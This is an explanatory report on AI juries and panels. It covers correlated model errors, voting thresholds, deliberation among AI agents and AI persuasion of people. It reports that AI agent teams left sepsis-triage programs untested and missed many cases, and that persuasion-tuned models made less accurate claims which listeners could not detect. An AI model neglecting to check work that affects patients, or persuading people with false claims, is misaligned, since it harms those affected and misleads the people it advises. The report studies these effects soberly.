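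A majority can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models averaged 0.75, and 15 independent voters with that accuracy would have reached a correct majority about 98% of the time, so unequal ability alone doesn't account for the result. A few of the hardest questions were unfair because they depended on documents the models never received.

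Other panels have outperformed all their members, including one in *SynthAVE* (2026) that checked product labels for online shops. It did so with 21 combinations of model and prompt that supplied only about 2.6 effective votes. Li, Yu and Li found that replacing one or two of the strongest models in a small panel with less accurate but less redundant ones raised the majority's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

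Organisers can also change how many votes a decision needs. Suppose a panel has five members who vote independently, and each approves a good proposal with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.25. Good and bad proposals are equally common, but approving a bad one does four times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Majority rule rejects 5.8% of good proposals and approves 10.4% of bad ones, so its weighted error is 0.058 + 4 × 0.104, or 0.47. If approval takes four votes, the panel rejects 26.3% of good proposals but approves only 1.6% of bad ones, and the weighted error falls to 0.33.

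Correlation removes this protection. Five copies that always vote alike would lose 0.2 + 4 × 0.25, or 1.2, under any threshold. The effect is largest under a unanimity rule: five independent members would all approve a bad proposal about once in a thousand times, compared with once in four for five copies. Criminal juries that need unanimity to convict rely on the same protection, so putting copies of one model in several seats would weaken it.

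Li and Hai tested whether measured errors can guide the choice of threshold. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, marking mathematical solutions, reviewing code and spotting popular misconceptions. They estimated each model's error rates and correlations on half of the items, chose thresholds for a range of costs, and tested them on the other half. The loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.25 under majority rule, 52.50 with thresholds that took account of costs but assumed independence, and 50.77 with thresholds that also used the measured correlations.

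Most of the improvement came from weighing the two kinds of mistake, which an organiser could also do for a human panel. Correlations still changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. The method needs test cases with known answers that resemble the real ones. Such cases are plentiful in code review but scarce in criminal trials, where nobody may ever learn whether the verdict was right.

### A mixed panel of people and AI agents

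When the correlation differs between pairs of members, the effective number of votes is n² divided by the sum of all entries in the correlation matrix. This matrix lists the correlation between every two members, with 1s on the diagonal. If all pairs have the same correlation, the formula reduces to the earlier one.

As an illustration with assumed numbers, suppose all members are equally accurate, and the correlation between two members' errors is 0.4 if both are AI and 0.1 otherwise. For twelve humans, the correlation matrix sums to 12 + 132 × 0.1 = 25.2, so their votes are equivalent to 144/25.2 = 5.7 independent votes. For six humans and six AI members, it sums to 12 + 30 × 0.4 + 102 × 0.1 = 34.2, which gives 4.2 independent votes. Twelve AI members give 2.2.

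The correlation of 0.1 between human and AI members may be too low. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared human and AI judgements on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The errors of a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model had a correlation of 0.60 with each other and 0.41 with the errors of the human raters. Each human answer was the most common one among three raters, which cancels some personal mistakes, so the correlation for a single person is probably lower. The last column of the table therefore uses 0.6 between AI members and 0.3 between a human and an AI member.

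| Panel (illustration) | Effective votes, first set of correlations | Effective votes, less favourable set |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve humans | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Six humans | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Six humans and two AI members | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Six humans and six AI members | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Twelve AI members | 2.2 | 1.6 |

Six humans alone are equivalent to 4.0 independent votes, and adding six AI members raises that by only 0.2. Adding two would have raised it more, because each further AI member mostly repeats the other AI members and dilutes the human votes. Under the less favourable correlations, even the first AI member with a full vote lowers the count. The hospital panel from the start of this report, with seven humans and five AI agents, would have 4.6 independent votes under the first set of correlations, or 3.3 if the five agents were copies that always voted alike.

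### When a correlated panel is still better

A panel with few effective votes can still be accurate. Copies that always agree are exactly as accurate as one copy. To outperform a human panel, that copy must be right more often than the human majority, not just more often than the average person. If nine people judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the copy must be right more than 90% of the time. If each person is right 60% of the time, 74% is enough. Real people's errors are correlated too, which usually lowers the accuracy the AI panel needs.

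Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, show that accuracy can outweigh independence. They had models choose the better of two answers to a prompt. Three frontier models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had an error correlation of 0.56, which made their votes equivalent to 1.41 independent votes, but their majority was right on 93.3% of 400 pairs. Five smaller models were equivalent to 2.77 independent votes, and their majority was right on 70.5%. Independence matters most when the models available for a panel are about equally accurate. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the frontier models were individually right on 71% and the smaller ones on 65%, and the frontier majority scored 68.0% against 69.0% for the smaller models. A panel of eleven that included both kinds did best, with 71.3%.

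Some direct comparisons favour AI over people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared a majority of human raters with a majority of 20 answers sampled from AI, and the humans did better on only one dataset. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) had two specially trained models and 48 experts judge 89 management research pitches. The models were right on 62.9% of them and the experts' majority on 41.6%. Because the experts' majority was right less than half the time, adding more experts of the same kind would not fix the problem. But the experts were right on 13 pitches that the models got wrong.

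People can therefore add something to a more accurate AI, provided there is a way to tell when to follow them. In the data of Shi and colleagues, a Claude Sonnet model was right on 65.3% of items and the human committees on 62.5%. Choosing the right source every time would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The automatic methods the team tried for choosing between them did slightly worse on average than the better source alone. The team had screened out easier tasks, leaving ones on which AI models often failed, so the potential gain may be smaller elsewhere.

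A simple alternative is to let one human and one machine judge independently and call in a second human only if they disagree. The result is the same as a majority vote of all three. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) models when this works best. If people's errors are strongly correlated with each other but only weakly with the machine's, this procedure can beat both the machine and a majority of three people, even when the machine is less accurate than a person. If people err independently of each other and the machine tends to repeat their mistakes, the advantage disappears and a third human would be the better choice, though this pattern is unlikely.

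### Reading agreement among AI advisers

The members of an accurate but correlated panel agree most of the time whether they are right or wrong, so it is easy to read too much into their agreement. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how strong the evidence from agreement is when advisers are independent. If each adviser is right with probability p, each extra vote in the majority's margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by p/(1 − p). With advisers who are right 70% of the time, an 8–6 vote has a margin of two and gives odds of 5.4 to 1, or a probability of about 84%. A 9–0 vote gives odds of about 2,000 to 1.

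Kohli's nine models were right 68% of the time on average, and the odds that a unanimous vote was right were only 10 to 1. If the voters are copies that always agree, a unanimous vote is no more likely to be right than one copy's answer.

Too little disagreement can be a sign that advisers share errors. Nine independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would all agree in only 4% of cases, whereas Kohli's models agreed on 32%. Easy questions also produce agreement, so an observer has to allow for difficulty and unequal ability before concluding that advisers share errors. Sasahara and colleagues call the shortfall in disagreement that remains after these allowances a "dissent deficit", but caution that its size doesn't yet show how strong the dependence between advisers is. Split votes are normal when advisers are independent, even if they are accurate. Among twenty independent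 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two dissent from the rest in 61% of cases, although the majority is almost never wrong.

People tend to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants saw the separate outputs that an AI system had derived from different kinds of data. The system's advice was right 75% of the time whether these outputs agreed or conflicted, but participants followed it more often when the outputs agreed. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants' final answers matched those of a unanimous AI panel 94% to 99% of the time across three tasks, compared with 53% to 67% for the majority answer when the panel was most divided. Following a unanimous panel more readily is sensible if its members make independent errors, but participants could not tell from the votes whether they did.

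Analysts can make the same mistake with statistics. Hossain and colleagues compared two ways of testing whether one AI system's answers were better than another's. In up to 28% of their comparisons, the difference was significant only if the analyst counted every model's vote as a separate observation. It is safer to check how often the panel's unanimous answers and its narrow majorities were right on similar cases with known outcomes. This check doesn't assume that the votes are independent, but it has to be repeated when the models change.

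## Discussion among AI members: verdicts, reasons and range of views

Discussion lets members learn from each other, which voting alone does not. If one juror notices that a witness could not have seen the door, a secret ballot records only that juror's vote for acquittal, but in a discussion the juror may persuade the other eleven. Discussion can also spread a confident member's mistake. Only experiments can settle whether it helps a group of AI agents, and the results are easiest to interpret when the question has a right answer.

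### Three models in a chat room

In earlier experiments, people estimated quantities alone and then agreed on a number in small groups. The average of a few groups' numbers was more accurate than the average of many individual estimates. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) repeated this design with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, three small, cheap models from different companies.

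Each model first answered alone and wrote a short justification. One copy of each then entered a simulated chat room, with a prompt that included its own answer but not the others'. The models posted messages in random order for up to ten rounds, stopping early if all three gave the same answer. Their messages were about seven words long, to match those in the human experiments. Afterwards, each model received the transcript and answered again in private.

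In one task, models estimated how many plastic disks were in a jar, using 14 photographs with true counts between 38 and 589. The average of a group's first estimates was typically off by a factor of 2.8, and the number the group agreed on was off by a factor of 2.5. Individual models improved more, from a factor of 3.0 before the discussion to 2.5 in their private answers afterwards. Models that saw each other's estimates but couldn't discuss them improved less.

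Discussion also helped the models spot sabotage by another AI agent and rate 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large AI conference, if the conference's own decisions are taken as correct. In forecasts for the 2026 football World Cup, the groups that discussed came closer to the outcome than the independent models in 31 of 44 cases. The groups were about as accurate as prices on the betting market Polymarket, although the models had no access to news. With only 44 outcomes, a small difference in accuracy between the groups and the market would be hard to detect.

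Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion, whichever of the three models was used. Mixed groups often failed to beat their best member. The average of Gemini's independent answers was more accurate than the mixed groups' agreed answers on the jar and the World Cup, and the average of Claude's was more accurate on the conference papers. An organiser who knew which model was best at a task would have done better to use it alone. But Gemini was the best of the three at counting disks and the worst at rating papers, so discussion in a mixed group gave some protection against picking the wrong model.

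Both findings could arise because discussion in a mixed group shifts weight towards the member with the better answer, while a group of copies has no better member to follow. A mixed group could improve this way without anyone producing a new argument. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues conclude that the discussion added information beyond averaging, but a weighted average that favoured the stronger model might have achieved a similar gain. Comparing the groups' answers with such an average, using weights set on other questions, would help to show whether discussion did more than shift weight.

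### Wrong majorities and unchecked work

A group can settle on a wrong answer even when one member has the right answer and sound reasons for it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, studied such cases with small versions of two older models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Across four tests of mathematics and academic knowledge, debate followed by a majority vote averaged 56.3%, while taking the most common of several independent answers averaged 53.2%. On the academic knowledge test alone, debate did slightly worse, with 67.6% against 68.3%.

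The team then replaced the vote with an auditor, a model that finds the step where the agents' reasoning diverges and compares what follows. This raised the average to 59.9%. On school mathematics, the auditor recovered the right answer in 65% of the cases where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right. Majority voting, by definition, recovers none of these. A standard LLM judge did no better overall than counting votes, so simply having a model read the answers isn't enough.

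The wrong majorities may have existed before the agents debated, so these results don't show that debate caused them. An auditor can also check the steps in a mathematical argument, unlike a juror's doubt about a witness. Sometimes discussion has little effect on AI members. In the experiment described in the first section, each human judge debated with two LLM judges, and only the humans became significantly more accurate.

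Groups can also do worse because of how they divide the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model, one as manager and eight as programmers. Each single agent or team had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose what to sacrifice.

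Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, wrote programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A model's behavior alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor predictor of how a team of its copies will behave on another task.

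The transcripts suggest that teams did worse because their agents were less likely to test the complete program on real data, to notice the harm, and to fix it once they had noticed it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have observed it in human bystanders. After the analysis allowed for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4. The behaviours explained the gap on the news task less well.

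Unlike jurors, the programmers in the basic design couldn't message each other. A program that misses sepsis cases also saves money, so the lower safety score reflects a choice as well as a mistake. The study used only Claude models, and another Claude model labelled the transcripts. Like software teams, though, deliberating groups divide work. An assembly may split its evidence among small groups, and one referee may assume that the other has checked the statistics.

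Neither a group chat nor having the agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most effective remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any agent's part of it, and to give every agent a written safety specification. On a deliberating panel, the equivalent of that agent would be a member who has to check the whole case and can reopen questions that others consider settled.

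Experiments directly support two conditions for a gain from discussion. The members must differ, since the gain disappeared when Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues made the members copies of one another. Somebody must also be responsible for the whole question. In the chat-room experiments, every model had answered the whole question before speaking, whereas each programmer in the software teams had only one part. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that weighing reasons can also work better than counting votes, at least when somebody can check the reasons.

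### What one mock trial can show

The AI jury in the mock trial at UNC School of Law met both conditions, because its members, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, came from different companies and each considered the whole case. The defendant, a 17-year-old, had stood behind the victim while another student demanded money, and the jury had to decide whether he had helped with the robbery. ChatGPT first relied on the victim's consistent identification of him. After the discussion, it concluded that the prosecution also had to prove shared intent or actual help, and that the evidence for this was ambiguous. This reason is legally relevant, though it may not be what changed the vote.

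Neither the AI jurors' acquittal nor the real conviction is evidence of whether the AI jurors were right. An appeal court upheld the conviction, but appeal courts normally ask whether the evidence could support a verdict, not whether they would have reached it themselves. A human jury might also have acquitted, since juries tend to be more lenient than judges.

The three chatbots' acquittal does not show that they can judge guilt accurately, because a jury that acquits everybody would have returned the same verdict. To measure accuracy, researchers would need cases with both guilty and innocent defendants, and would need to know the correct verdicts from other evidence. If the true accuracy were about 80%, they would need around 250 such cases to estimate it to within 5 percentage points. They would also need to run each case several times, because the same models can give different answers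 to the same evidence.

The trial raised doubt about whether the models applied the legal standard. Some gave confidence scores of around 0.55 while describing themselves as undecided. Matthew Kotzen, the philosopher on the panel, pointed out that a juror who is only 55% sure of guilt should acquit, because the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Eisha Jain, a law professor on the same panel, thought the AI deliberation lacked the reasoning that human jurors draw from their own lives, such as how they judged situations when they were 15. She also doubted that a model would consider jury nullification, in which jurors acquit despite the evidence because they think the case should never have come to court. Joseph Kennedy, who designed the exercise, noted that most defendants accept a plea bargain and never get a trial, so the alternative to an AI jury might be no jury for them.

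Larger studies can vary the case and the jurors. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) tested simulated jurors with different profiles on controversial criminal cases, and varied the defendant's background and emotional appeals. The jurors' first impressions were hard to change, and a statement from the defendant could help or harm the defendant's case. The jurors' assigned ideology and their affinity with the defendant also affected their decisions. These patterns resemble findings about people, but the simulated jurors did not discuss the cases with each other, so the study covers only decisions made before deliberation, something like a first ballot.

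### What unanimity protects

A unanimity rule gives every juror a veto over conviction, so the majority has to answer a lone juror's doubts or at least wear that juror down. The rule protects an innocent defendant only if some juror notices the weakness in the case and then holds out until the others change their minds or the jury hangs.

Similar jurors weaken the first step. Suppose each juror has a 20% chance of noticing a flaw in the prosecution's case. If twelve people judge independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. With seven people and five copies of one model that always judge alike, there are only eight separate chances, and the figure falls to 83%. With twelve copies it is 20%, the same as for one juror. Real people share blind spots too, so 93% is optimistic. Random sampling may make one copy dissent, but that dissent is partly luck and may vanish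 in a rerun.

The second step fails if agents give way too easily. Across the four studies by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, 1,241 of 1,244 mixed groups reached agreement within ten rounds. Most models also kept the agreed answer in private. On 82 of the 100 conference papers, their later ratings matched it exactly. The models were instructed to seek consensus, and agreement was usually an improvement on these tasks. But a jury that almost always agrees gives a defendant little of the protection that a hung jury provides when one juror has a doubt the others can't answer.

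Human jurors also give way to the majority, as shown by how the side with the most votes on the first ballot usually wins. For a jury with AI members, a court could compare the private votes before and after discussion and record the reason for each change. If the AI members nearly always moved to the majority, a unanimous verdict would provide little more protection than the first majority vote.

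### Scoring a discussion without a right answer

A group's decision on whether a town should pave a road through a rainforest cannot be checked against a known answer. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) therefore measured whether group members connected reasons to policies in the same way. Its Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) compares how far members agree on the considerations with how far they agree on what to do.

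One case was a citizens' jury of twelve people in Queensland, Australia, on the future of a road through the Daintree rainforest. The members rated statements on questions such as whether erosion from the road was damaging coral reefs, and ranked five options that ranged from paving the road to closing it. Two members' rankings should differ about as much as their views on the reefs, tourism and access to remote areas do.

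For each pair of members i and j, let r be the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and q the correlation between their rankings of the policies. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the index as

DRI = 1 − 2 × (the average of |r − q| over all pairs).

With two people there is only one pair. Suppose their ratings of the considerations correlate at 0.6 but their rankings of the policies at only 0.1. The gap is 0.5, so the DRI is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. After a discussion the correlations are −0.2 and −0.3. The gap is now 0.1 and the DRI is 0.8, even though they disagree more about both. The DRI rises because their level of disagreement about the policies is now closer to their level of disagreement about the considerations, so the index doesn't reward consensus as such.

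Flechtner puts the range of the index at −1 to 1, but the printed formula allows lower scores. If two people gave matching ratings and opposite rankings, the gap would be 2 and the score 1 − 2 × 2 = −3. Niemeyer and colleagues define the gap geometrically, as the distance of a point from the line on which the two correlations are equal, and treat a strongly negative score as hypothetical. The minimum would be −1 if the average gap were subtracted once instead of twice, but the simulated scores in Veri's *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* (2026) match the doubled version, so the minimum appears to be −3. Groups of three or more can't score that low, because three people can't all hold opposite rankings to one another. The scaling is the same for people and AI agents, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

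In the Queensland jury the DRI rose from −0.07 to 0.49, and it rose in 16 of the 19 human forums that Niemeyer and colleagues analysed. They considered whether conformity could explain these increases. If members adopted the group's favourite policy but kept their own views on the considerations, the gap would normally widen and the score would fall. Conformity on both could raise the score, but in their data members who still disagreed also became more consistent.

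A high score is harder to interpret when the members are AI agents. Five agents that gave identical answers would have correlations of 1 on both measures and a perfect DRI before any discussion. With 30 statements and five policies, random answers would average about 0.1, not zero. In the variant Veri used, which correlates questions instead of members, random answers scored 0.39 for groups of 30 and 0.68 for groups of 100. Veri proposes giving less weight to weak correlations, particularly for LLM answers, which may have no stable structure behind them. It is safer to look at how the score changes during a discussion and how much the members differed at the start.

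### Discussions on twelve assembly topics

Flechtner applied the index to 1,980 runs, each with a group of five AI agents. The topics came from twelve real citizens' assemblies and similar forums, whose members had answered the same questions before and after deliberating. The agents ran on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, some with extended reasoning. Two of the eleven set-ups mixed models from different companies.

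In a third of the runs, the agents answered the questionnaire twice without discussion, which shows how much their answers change by chance. In another third, they received a one-line instruction to deliberate, and in the rest they received detailed instructions to give reasons, engage with the others' arguments and avoid premature consensus. Each discussion lasted two rounds.

Software also scored the transcripts for discourse quality, meaning how well speakers justify their positions and whether they show respect and respond to each other. The human benchmark for this score was Europolis, a Europe-wide deliberative poll. In the table, the AI groups' discourse score combines results from both kinds of instructions, while the other AI figures are only for the detailed instructions.

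| Measure | Human groups | AI groups |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality, from 0 to 4 | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Average distance between members' answers before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| The same distance after discussion | 17.6 | 6.8 |

The agents' discourse scores were about as high as people's, but their consistency rose less than a third as much. They also began with about a third of the human range of views. Groups that mixed models from different companies began with a wider range, about 9.5, which was half the human figure. During deliberation, the agents' views moved slightly apart, while people's moved closer together.

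The transcripts help to explain why the discussions were respectful but made little progress. The agents acknowledged each other's points, gave balanced lists of considerations and built elaborate policies together, but they rarely defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to disagree, one agent was usually developing a different part of a position they all shared. A score for respect and justification can't show this lack of disagreement, because it is easy to be respectful when no one really disagrees.

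### Giving the agents different views

One remedy is to give each agent a persona with its own viewpoint, which Flechtner tried in a pilot with 60 discussions on three topics. An algorithm sorted the human participants on each topic into five clusters by their ratings of the considerations. An LLM turned each cluster's most distinctive opinions into a description, and a second LLM checked that a reader could recover those opinions from it. Each of the five agents in a group received one description.

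The average distance between the agents' pre-discussion answers rose from 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human figure. The DRI fell by 0.06, which could be chance. The agents came to agree more on the considerations, by 0.066 on the correlation scale, but not on the policies. People discussing the same topics had converged on both, by 0.077 on the considerations and 0.104 on the policies.

The figures don't support Flechtner's inference that the agents adjusted their reasons to fit the policies they already preferred. That adjustment would have narrowed the gap between the two correlations and raised the DRI.

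The persona instructions offer a simpler explanation. Each agent was told to adopt its viewpoint "consistently in both survey responses and deliberation contributions", so one that kept its policy ranking may just have been following this instruction. Citizens at an assembly are given no such instruction. The groups were also more polarised than the assemblies they came from. On one topic, the five clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, yet each was represented by one agent. In a fairer test, seats would be allotted in proportion to cluster size and the agents would be told that they may change their minds.

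### How far the comparison holds

The main study's design made a narrow range of views likely. Flechtner set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, to zero, so each model always gave its most probable answer. Five agents with the same model, the same instructions and no persona have almost no reason to differ before the discussion. Because they start nearly alike, they can hardly converge further, and even small random changes will push them apart. The mixed groups are more informative about AI panels in general, but their members' views still differed less than people's did.

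The discussions were also much more limited than the human ones. Each agent spoke twice, without the days of briefings and expert questioning that a human assembly gets. A human group that exchanged ten short speeches might not gain much either. Niemeyer and colleagues found that group-building at the start raised the DRI most, especially when members worked out their own rules for the discussion, and the agents had nothing comparable. In the second questionnaire, the agents saw their earlier answers and were asked to update them in light of the discussion, which could itself encourage changes.

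The difference in DRI gains between agents and people is less certain than the averages suggest, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap. They run from −0.004 to 0.076 for the agents and from 0.026 to 0.196 for people. Flechtner found the agents' largest gain, about 0.24, on the future of a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and losses on contested questions such as Swiss healthcare reform. But some topics may be hard for people as well as agents. In the human data that Veri reports, 56 people who deliberated on Swiss health costs gained only 0.01.

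Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, and it is unclear whether they would do better. An earlier study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri, which Flechtner summarises, compared 54 LLMs with 526 people from 24 deliberations. The LLMs averaged 0.18 on the index and the people 0.34, and newer or larger models did not score consistently higher. The comparison favoured the people because they had already deliberated, whereas the models had not seen the discussions, but 31 of the 54 models were still on a par with the people on average.

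Flechtner concludes that LLMs may support human deliberation, for instance by summarising information or prompting people to reflect, but shouldn't count as deliberators themselves. The evidence supports this most strongly for a panel of copies of one model, which would have little to deliberate about. It is weaker for a panel of people with one or two AI members, because none of the 1,980 groups included a human. The people on such a panel would supply most of the range of views. A single AI member could widen that range by raising a consideration everyone else had missed, or narrow it if the others found its arguments too persuasive.

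## How AI members influence human members

An AI member can change people's minds by argument, when it gives them a reason they hadn't considered, or through conformity, when they move towards a position merely because the AI member and others hold it. Deliberation is supposed to let good arguments change minds, but people who only conform support a position without contributing a reason for it. AI systems can also steer a group by moderating it or drafting its statements.

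An AI member may also affect which ideas come up. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, had 221 students talk in nine online threads about everyday subjects such as Thanksgiving. Some threads contained only people, while others included AI participants. The students' own posts had an average similarity of 0.40 in the all-human threads and about 0.30 in the others, on a scale where 1 means the closest match in meaning, so students raised a wider range of ideas when AI took part. The AI participants also answered posts that everyone else had ignored. In the all-human threads, 63% of students who posted got no reply, compared with 21% to 27% where AI was present. Nine threads on harmless subjects are weak evidence, and the study did not measure changes of opinion, but the results count against the assumption that AI members always narrow a discussion.

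### What makes an AI speaker persuasive

An AI speaker can cite facts on almost any subject, tailor its arguments to the listener, and keep going without losing patience. Each extra message also costs almost nothing. Experiments suggest that some of these advantages matter more than others.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI is more persuasive when it tailors its arguments to the person. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than against a human debater. Without those details, GPT-4 had no reliable advantage over human debaters.

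A much larger set of experiments found that giving an LLM personal details about participants made it only slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models by having 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with an LLM. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after. Personal information added only 0.43 points to the model's effect, while instructing it to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Some techniques from political campaigning, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Chatting with a model moved people 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

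### AI against expert human persuaders

We can learn little about deliberation from these effects unless AI is more persuasive than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the two directly in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Listeners did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

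The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion on a 100-point scale, relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
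| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Human members also differ in how persuasive they are, so some imbalance is normal. Elite debaters moved people 3.6 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and AI moved them 8.2 points further. Seating an AI member that argues for one side could therefore unbalance a panel more than seating an elite debater.

AI's lead seems to come mostly from how much it writes. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

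Assemblies already limit speaking time, and this result suggests that these limits would remove much of an AI member's advantage. The AI would still be more persuasive than an average member, because even at human speed it matched coached debaters, who changed people's views about twice as much as ordinary members of the public did.

In all these experiments, the AI had instructions to persuade and the listener was alone with it. On a panel, other members can respond, and someone may know that a claim is false, so the AI's advantage could be smaller. But an AI member might also persuade several people with one speech.

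### True claims, lasting effects and action

Persuading people with facts counts in AI's favour only if the facts are right. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. For example, 62% of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

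The false claims may be a side effect of making many claims. When the team told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive. Listeners can't be relied on to catch the errors. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and the listener's sense that the persuader had made things up. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so an organiser's choice of model affects how accurate the claims are.

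Most of the persuasion fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with experts, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Fading is less reassuring for a panel than for an election campaign, because a jury votes within hours or days and its verdict stands even if its members later return to their old opinions.

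A change in people's opinions is also a poor guide to what they will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions after a conversation with AI. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other, but the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Instructions to inform people about the issue were among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An AI member could therefore influence a panel without changing anyone's mind, for instance by prompting quiet members who already agree with it to speak up or insist on a vote.

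### When a changed mind is a problem

An AI member's influence on a panel is not objectionable merely because it is large. If the AI persuades the other members with true and relevant facts that none of them knew, the panel has gained. Similarly, a juror who changes their vote after learning that the witness could not have seen the door has done what a juror should do.

An AI model can be persuasive whether or not it is right. The 707 issues in the 2025 experiments included both left-wing and right-wing positions, and the models were persuasive on average across them. If the same model can argue either side successfully, its success is weak evidence that its side is correct. The group's decision may then depend on which side the operator told the model to argue. Human groups have the same problem with a skilled lawyer, so trials give each side a lawyer.

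An organiser could similarly have AI argue each side, or ask the AI member to make the best case for every option. This would balance the volume of argument, but listeners would still have to sort through many claims, some of them false. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that people may be unable to absorb so many claims or work out which ones matter.

Another approach is to judge AI influence by comparing it with the influence of a process people already regard as fair. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use deliberative polls as that process. They took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each one a topic and one of six LLMs, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed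 their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The models were not told to persuade anyone.

For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average opinion change after the chats with the change in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the chats too. The association was statistically significant both for the proposals about chatbots and for those about American politics. It did not appear among people who had talked with a chatbot about travel, so merely using a chatbot doesn't explain it.

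This is limited evidence against the fear that ordinary chatbots push opinion in directions that informed discussion would not. An association across proposals can be positive even if the chats moved opinion the wrong way, or much too far, on several of them. The association also concerns averages, so it doesn't show that the people who changed their minds were the ones who would have done so at a poll.

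The association also doesn't show that people changed their minds for similar reasons. The poll results predate the models, so the training text may have included the arguments that won at the polls, or even reports of the outcome. More than half of the proposals were about chatbots, a subject on which an AI system is hardly neutral. People in a deliberative poll can also reach the wrong conclusion, in which case a model that moved people the other way might have given the better argument. Hewitt and colleagues accept this last point and advise against training models to match the polls.

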